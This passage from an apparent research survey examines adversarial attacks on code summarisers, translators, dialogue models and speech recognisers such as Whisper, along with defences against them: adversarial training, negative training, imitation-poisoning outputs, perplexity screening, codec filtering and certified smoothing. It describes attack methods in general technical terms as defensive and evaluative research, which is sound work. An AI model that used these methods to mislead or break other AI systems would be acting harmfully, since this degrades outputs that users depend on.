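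*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) reports that renaming at most two or three identifiers sharply reduced the quality of generated code comments. A model that also retrieves similar code was more robust. *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned* (2023) found that attacks on two other models relied heavily on renaming. *CodeAttack* (2022) describes an attack that cut BLEU by almost 50% in code summarisation by four models, including the encoder-decoder model CodeT5.

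### When the guarantee fails

A proof about an edit applies only if the edit meets the proof's conditions. Srikant and colleagues also insert print statements, which they say do not change the program's semantics. Strictly speaking, the extra output is a change, and it could break another program that reads it. Renaming a function's parameters is also risky, because in Python other code may refer to a parameter by name and will stop working if only the function is changed.

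Such mistakes may be common. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 kinds of edit that 28 publications describe as preserving a program's behaviour. They implemented 39 of these, using material shared by four of the publications, and inspected up to 20 altered functions for each. They found that 23 of the 39 edits changed what the code did. Some of the errors may have arisen because they applied the edits to different code from that used in the original studies. Even so, a claim that a constraint holds by construction needs testing.

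### What names tell the reader

An edit that preserves a program's behaviour can still change what a good summary would contain. Any programmer would call a function whose only line is `return celsius * 1.8 + 32` a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the variable is renamed to give `return price * 1.8 + 32`, the function looks like an 80% markup plus a fixed charge. Both versions return the same number for the same input, so the attack satisfies its constraint. But if the model then predicts a function name related to prices, it has made the same inference that a human reader would.

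Srikant and colleagues justify renaming by arguing that names serve only to help people understand the program. Names are therefore irrelevant to a compiler, but a summary also exists to help people understand the program, so for a summariser they are part of the evidence. Some of the successful attacks in these experiments may therefore be invalid, just as a keyword attack is invalid if it writes the keyword into the source sentence. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) cites a 2022 argument that adversarial code should preserve both its behaviour and its "natural semantics", the meaning it has for human readers.

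An attack on code can also make it less readable. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* notes that every change in code is perceptible, although renaming some variables doesn't make the code harder to read. Limiting the number of edited sites keeps most of a program readable, but the attack can still replace the one name that explained the program's purpose.

### How exactly each rule can be checked

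| Task | What a program can verify | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Which letters, words or sentences changed | Whether the facts, and their relative importance, are the same |
| Search ranking | That the whole original text is still there | Whether the additions make the document less useful |
| Speech recognition | How strong the added sound is, or that the speech itself is unaltered | Whether listeners hear the same words |
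| Program code | That an edit is of a kind that cannot change behaviour | Whether the names still explain the code |

Code allows the most exact constraint, that the edited program must behave the same as the original, but the constraint's usefulness depends on the task. A model that translates Java into C# only has to produce a program with the same behaviour, so this constraint covers nearly everything that matters, and renaming a variable is a fair test. For a model that summarises code, the same constraint leaves out much of what the summary describes.

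The constraint on speech is less exact, but people can check it better. Volunteers can transcribe an altered recording, and their transcripts can be scored with the same error rate as the model's. Summarisation has no equivalent check, because two careful people can write different summaries of the same unaltered article.

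## Using constrained attacks to train and protect models

A developer who can generate inputs that break a model can also train the model on them. In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked versions of its training sentences, paired with the correct outputs. Let $x$ be a source sentence, $x'$ its attacked version and $y$ the reference translation. The loss is

$$L'(x, y) = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{NLL}(x, y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{NLL}(x', y)$$

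where NLL is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model sees only attacked sentences.

Both terms use the same reference, because nobody writes a new translation for $x'$. If the attack changes "helps" to "hepls" in the policeman sentence, the original German translation is still correct, and the model learns to translate the sentence despite the typo. If the attack changes "helps" to "arrests", training teaches the model to translate "arrests" as "hilft".

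### Training with and without a content constraint

Michel and colleagues tested both kinds of training on their word-based LSTMs. They attacked three words in every training sentence, choosing all three from a single gradient computation, so training took less than twice as long as normal. The table gives their French-English results, where quality is chrF on unaltered text and damage is the relative fall in chrF under CharSwap attacks.

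| Training | Quality, $\alpha = 1$ | Quality, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Damage, $\alpha = 1$ | Damage, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (no attacks) | 55.67 | 55.67 | 23.60 | 23.60 |
| Unconstrained attacks | 53.39 | 55.55 | 25.67 | 24.92 |
| CharSwap attacks | 55.60 | 55.88 | 15.72 | 16.08 |

Michel and colleagues attribute the loss of quality under unconstrained training to sentences whose reference no longer fits. The figures for $\alpha = 0.5$ support this, since adding the original sentences back restores nearly all the quality. But adding them back doesn't make the model any more robust. The pattern is the same in Czech and German.

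The difference in robustness is harder to interpret. The test used CharSwap attacks, so one model was trained on the same kind of misspelling, while the other was trained mostly on real words in the wrong place. CharSwap training may have helped because it matched the test, not because it preserved meaning. Training a third model on kNN replacements would have helped to separate the two explanations. The models were also word-based and mapped every misspelling to the same unknown token, so a subword model might benefit less from CharSwap training.

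### Altered grammar in speech translation

Another constraint allows a word to be replaced only with a different form of the same word. *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) applies this constraint to attacks on models that translate speech directly into text. The attack changes the inflections of nouns, verbs and adjectives to imitate the errors of non-native speakers, skipping forms that sound the same as the original, which are common in French. A synthetic voice then reads out the altered text.

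Because synthesising speech for training is slow, they looked for a way to train on altered text alone. They first train the model to give the spoken and written versions of a word similar vectors. Then they feed it sentences in which the altered words come from text and the other words come from a mixture of speech and text, always with the original reference as the target. These are the BLEU scores, averaged over four language pairs:

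| Model | Recorded speech | Synthetic speech, unaltered | Synthetic speech, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 23.2 | 26.3 | 16.9 |
| Trained on altered text | 22.3 | 25.8 | 20.3 |
| Trained on altered speech | 19.7 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Training on altered text gives about 70% of the improvement with a quarter of the drop in quality on recorded speech. But the comparison is probably unfair to the other method, whose extra training used only altered examples. The text-based method kept unaltered recordings in its training loss, and Michel and colleagues' results suggest that this alone can protect quality.

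The constraint isn't perfect either, because changing "helps" to "helped" changes the tense, and a model that learns to translate both as "hilft" may start to ignore tense. However, Issam and colleagues cite a human evaluation in which the text version of the attack preserved meaning.

Some adversarial training shifts vectors instead of changing words. *Where to Defend?* (2026) reports that this restores the robustness of a Transformer that transmits text over a noisy channel. However, the tests also used shifted vectors, which may not correspond to any sentence.

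### Teaching a model what not to say

Adversarial training needs a correct output for every attacked input. The messages that gibbs-enum finds have none, since the search makes them up. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, therefore train the model away from the bad reply instead of towards a good one. For each listed bad reply $y^-$, gibbs-enum looks for an input $x^-$ that makes the reply probable enough to count as a hit. Training then alternates two updates of the parameters $\theta$ until the reply is no longer a hit:

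$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y^- \mid x^-), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x)$$

The first update makes the bad reply less probable. The second makes an ordinary reply from the training data more probable, so that the model keeps its normal behaviour. The procedure goes through the list 20 times and searches for new inputs each time.

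Changing an input's meaning does no harm here, because the input has no reference output. The plausibility constraint only steers training towards messages that people might send.

The main side effect was that repeated updates made harmless words, such as "i" and "you" in "I hate you", improbable in normal replies. He and Glass solved this by exempting seven frequent tokens, so that only "hate" is penalised in that sentence.

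They measured hits on a separate list of 500 bad replies, using plausible inputs. The larger training list adds 2,000 machine-made paraphrases to the original 500 replies. They applied the average criterion to Switchboard and the stricter minimum criterion to the other two.

| | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits before training | 5.2% | 21% | 13.6% |
| Hits after training on 500 replies | 1.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
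| Hits after training on 2,500 replies | 0% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Perplexity before training | 59.49 | 42.81 | 70.81 |
| Perplexity after training on 2,500 replies | 63.37 | 43.24 | 75.90 |

The drawback is therefore a 1% to 7% rise in the perplexity of real replies. He and Glass also compared the ten best replies from beam search before and after training, and more than 90% were the same. They report human ratings, which favour the retrained models, only for a second experiment that used negative training to discourage overused replies such as "i don't know". Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, object that this second use overlooks rarer generic replies and introduces rare, meaningless ones.

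The hit rates probably overstate the protection. No reply is on both lists, but many are close, such as "you are stupid" and "you are so stupid". The same search, gibbs-enum, produced the training inputs and measured the result, with only five starting points and five sweeps, compared with ten and fifty in the 2018 experiments. The retrained models may still produce some of the missed replies, from inputs that are harder for gibbs-enum to find. Testing the models with a different search would show how many.

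### Misleading an imitator

Wallace and colleagues tried to protect a translator by making it harder to imitate. Anyone who trains an imitation on the service's translations follows the gradients those translations produce. The defence returns a slightly different translation whose gradient points in another direction:

1. Translate the sentence normally to get $y$.
2. Generate 100 alternative translations.
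3. Discard those whose BLEU score against $y$ is below a threshold.
4. Compute the gradient that an imitator would get from each remaining candidate, and return the one whose gradient is at the largest angle to that of $y$.

The service doesn't have access to the imitator's parameters, so it estimates the gradients with ten saved versions of a Transformer. If no candidate passes the threshold, or the angle is small, it returns $y$. The changes can be minor. For one German sentence, "other places in the country" might become "other sites in the country".

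In tests on the researchers' own German-English models, 38% of malicious nonsense attacks transferred from the imitation to the original without the defence. With BLEU thresholds of 90, 80 and 70, the rate fell to 32.5%, 29.5% and 27%. The rate probably can't fall to zero, because 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. The defence prevented about 20% to 40% of the transfers above that 11.5% baseline.

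In one setting, the imitation model lost 1.8 BLEU points and the service's own translations lost 0.8, so the protection also gives honest users worse translations. The service also has to generate 100 candidates per sentence and compute gradients for them.

The defence offers no protection against an attacker who doesn't train an imitation model. TransFool's successful attacks on Google Translate used gradients from Marian, a public model that was not trained on Google's outputs.

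### Screening inputs by perplexity

A service can also compute each input's perplexity with a language model and reject anything above a limit. This would stop crude attacks such as the suffix dropper, which produces a jumble of word fragments.

In 2018, He and Glass searched for attacks with and without a minimum language-model score for the input. This amounts to attacking the model with and without a filter, so their results show roughly how well screening works against an attacker who knows the limit. For the models without attention, this limit cut hits under the minimum criterion by about a third on Ubuntu and by 70% on OpenSubtitles. Under the average criterion, the Ubuntu hit rate fell only from 53.9% to 48.6%.

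These reductions come from a very strict filter. The minimum score was the average for real text, so a service that enforced it might reject about half of its genuine users' messages. Users would tolerate only a lower minimum, which would stop fewer attacks.

Fluent adversarial text weakens screening further. An attacker can include the filter's score in the search, as a penalty or a hard constraint. Kalikman and colleagues' altered texts had slightly lower average perplexity than the originals, so a perplexity limit would hardly have separated them. NMT-Obfuscator adds only one word to two ordinary sentences, which barely changes the text's average perplexity. Checking each word separately would catch more odd words, but it would also flag rare names. Filters catch misspellings better, but they also reject text from people who make typos.

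### Cleaning up sound before transcription

Speech recognisers can filter a recording rather than reject it. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) passed recordings through neural codecs before giving them to Whisper. A neural codec compresses sound by replacing vectors with the nearest entries in fixed lists, then rebuilds the sound from those entries. This can remove small adversarial changes.

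Passing audio through a codec before it reached the base model protected it well against a simple attack. The attack added sound of at most a thousandth of the peak amplitude, which raised the model's word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%, while random noise of the same size had no effect. With the codec, the error rate under attack was between 8.94% and 11.07%, compared with 19.59% for ordinary MP3 compression.

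That attack ignored the codec. Accounting for the codec is difficult for the same reason as with text, because choosing the nearest entry gives no useful gradient. The standard workaround is to compute gradients as if the codec left the sound unchanged. An attack using this workaround left the error rate at only about 7%, even with the limit on the added sound five times higher.

Prescott and colleagues then used a weighted average of entries instead of the nearest entry, much as TWGA replaces single words with mixtures. This gave the attack a usable gradient, and error rates rose substantially. The medium compression levels that had looked safest lost most of their advantage. The earlier result of 7% was therefore largely due to a weak attack.

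Papers similarly disagree on whether removing high frequencies counters adversarial audio. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, suggest filtering them out to counter sounds that suppress part of Whisper's transcript. But *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses adversarial audio to protect speakers' privacy, reports that its method largely withstands a lower sampling rate, which also removes high frequencies.

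Other defences only try to detect an attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists two. One compares the transcript of a segment with that of the whole recording, and the other compares transcripts from several speech recognisers.

Like CharSwap training, adversarial training for speech may protect only against the kind of change used in training. Liao and colleagues found that adversarial training and input filters both helped Whisper-small resist waveform attacks but left it vulnerable to their own attack, which alters the vectors that represent speech sounds.

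### Guarantees for whole outputs

All these results depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try. A proof would cover every attack within a stated limit. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, prove such a result for a recogniser $f$ that adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each recording. If its word error rate against a sentence $s$ is below $k$ with probability at least $p > 0.5$, then after adding any sound $\delta$ with

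$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big)$$

it is still below $k$ with probability above 0.5. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 0.9$, the limit is about $1.28\,\sigma$.

This limit is very small because it applies to the whole recording. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second contain 160,000 samples, so the random noise has a total size of about $400\,\sigma$, roughly 300 times the limit. If the noise is 10 to 14 decibels quieter than the speech, as in the main experiments, the guarantee covers only sounds about 60 decibels quieter than the speech. Attacks on Whisper have succeeded with sounds 40 decibels quieter than the speech, which have about ten times the amplitude of those the guarantee covers. Computing the guarantee also requires running the model thousands of times per recording.

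The method works better in practice than the proof can show. Olivier and Raj transcribe 16 noisy copies and vote on each word, because 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts, so no whole sentence would win a vote. To force a chosen sentence on DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser, an attack designed to account for the defence had to be loud enough to hear easily, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 decibels instead of 27. The defence raised the error rate on clean speech from 8% to 11%.

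*STR-Cert* (2024) certifies whole outputs for models that read text in images. For one type of decoder, it finds every character that could score highest at each position under the permitted changes, then checks that all combinations give the same text. *CERT-ED* (2024) gives guarantees against a limited number of edits to written input, but only for classifiers.

No comparable guarantee for translation seems to have been published, and a limit on edits would be the wrong condition for one. A translator whose output never changed after a one-word edit would have to translate "helps" and "arrests" the same way. The guarantee should cover only edits that leave the correct translation unchanged. A program can't list those for most kinds of edit, but it can for misspellings. With at most one CharSwap change per word, the policeman sentence has fewer than 50,000 versions. At a thousand translations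 per second, a program could check them all in under a minute and establish whether the guarantee holds for that sentence.
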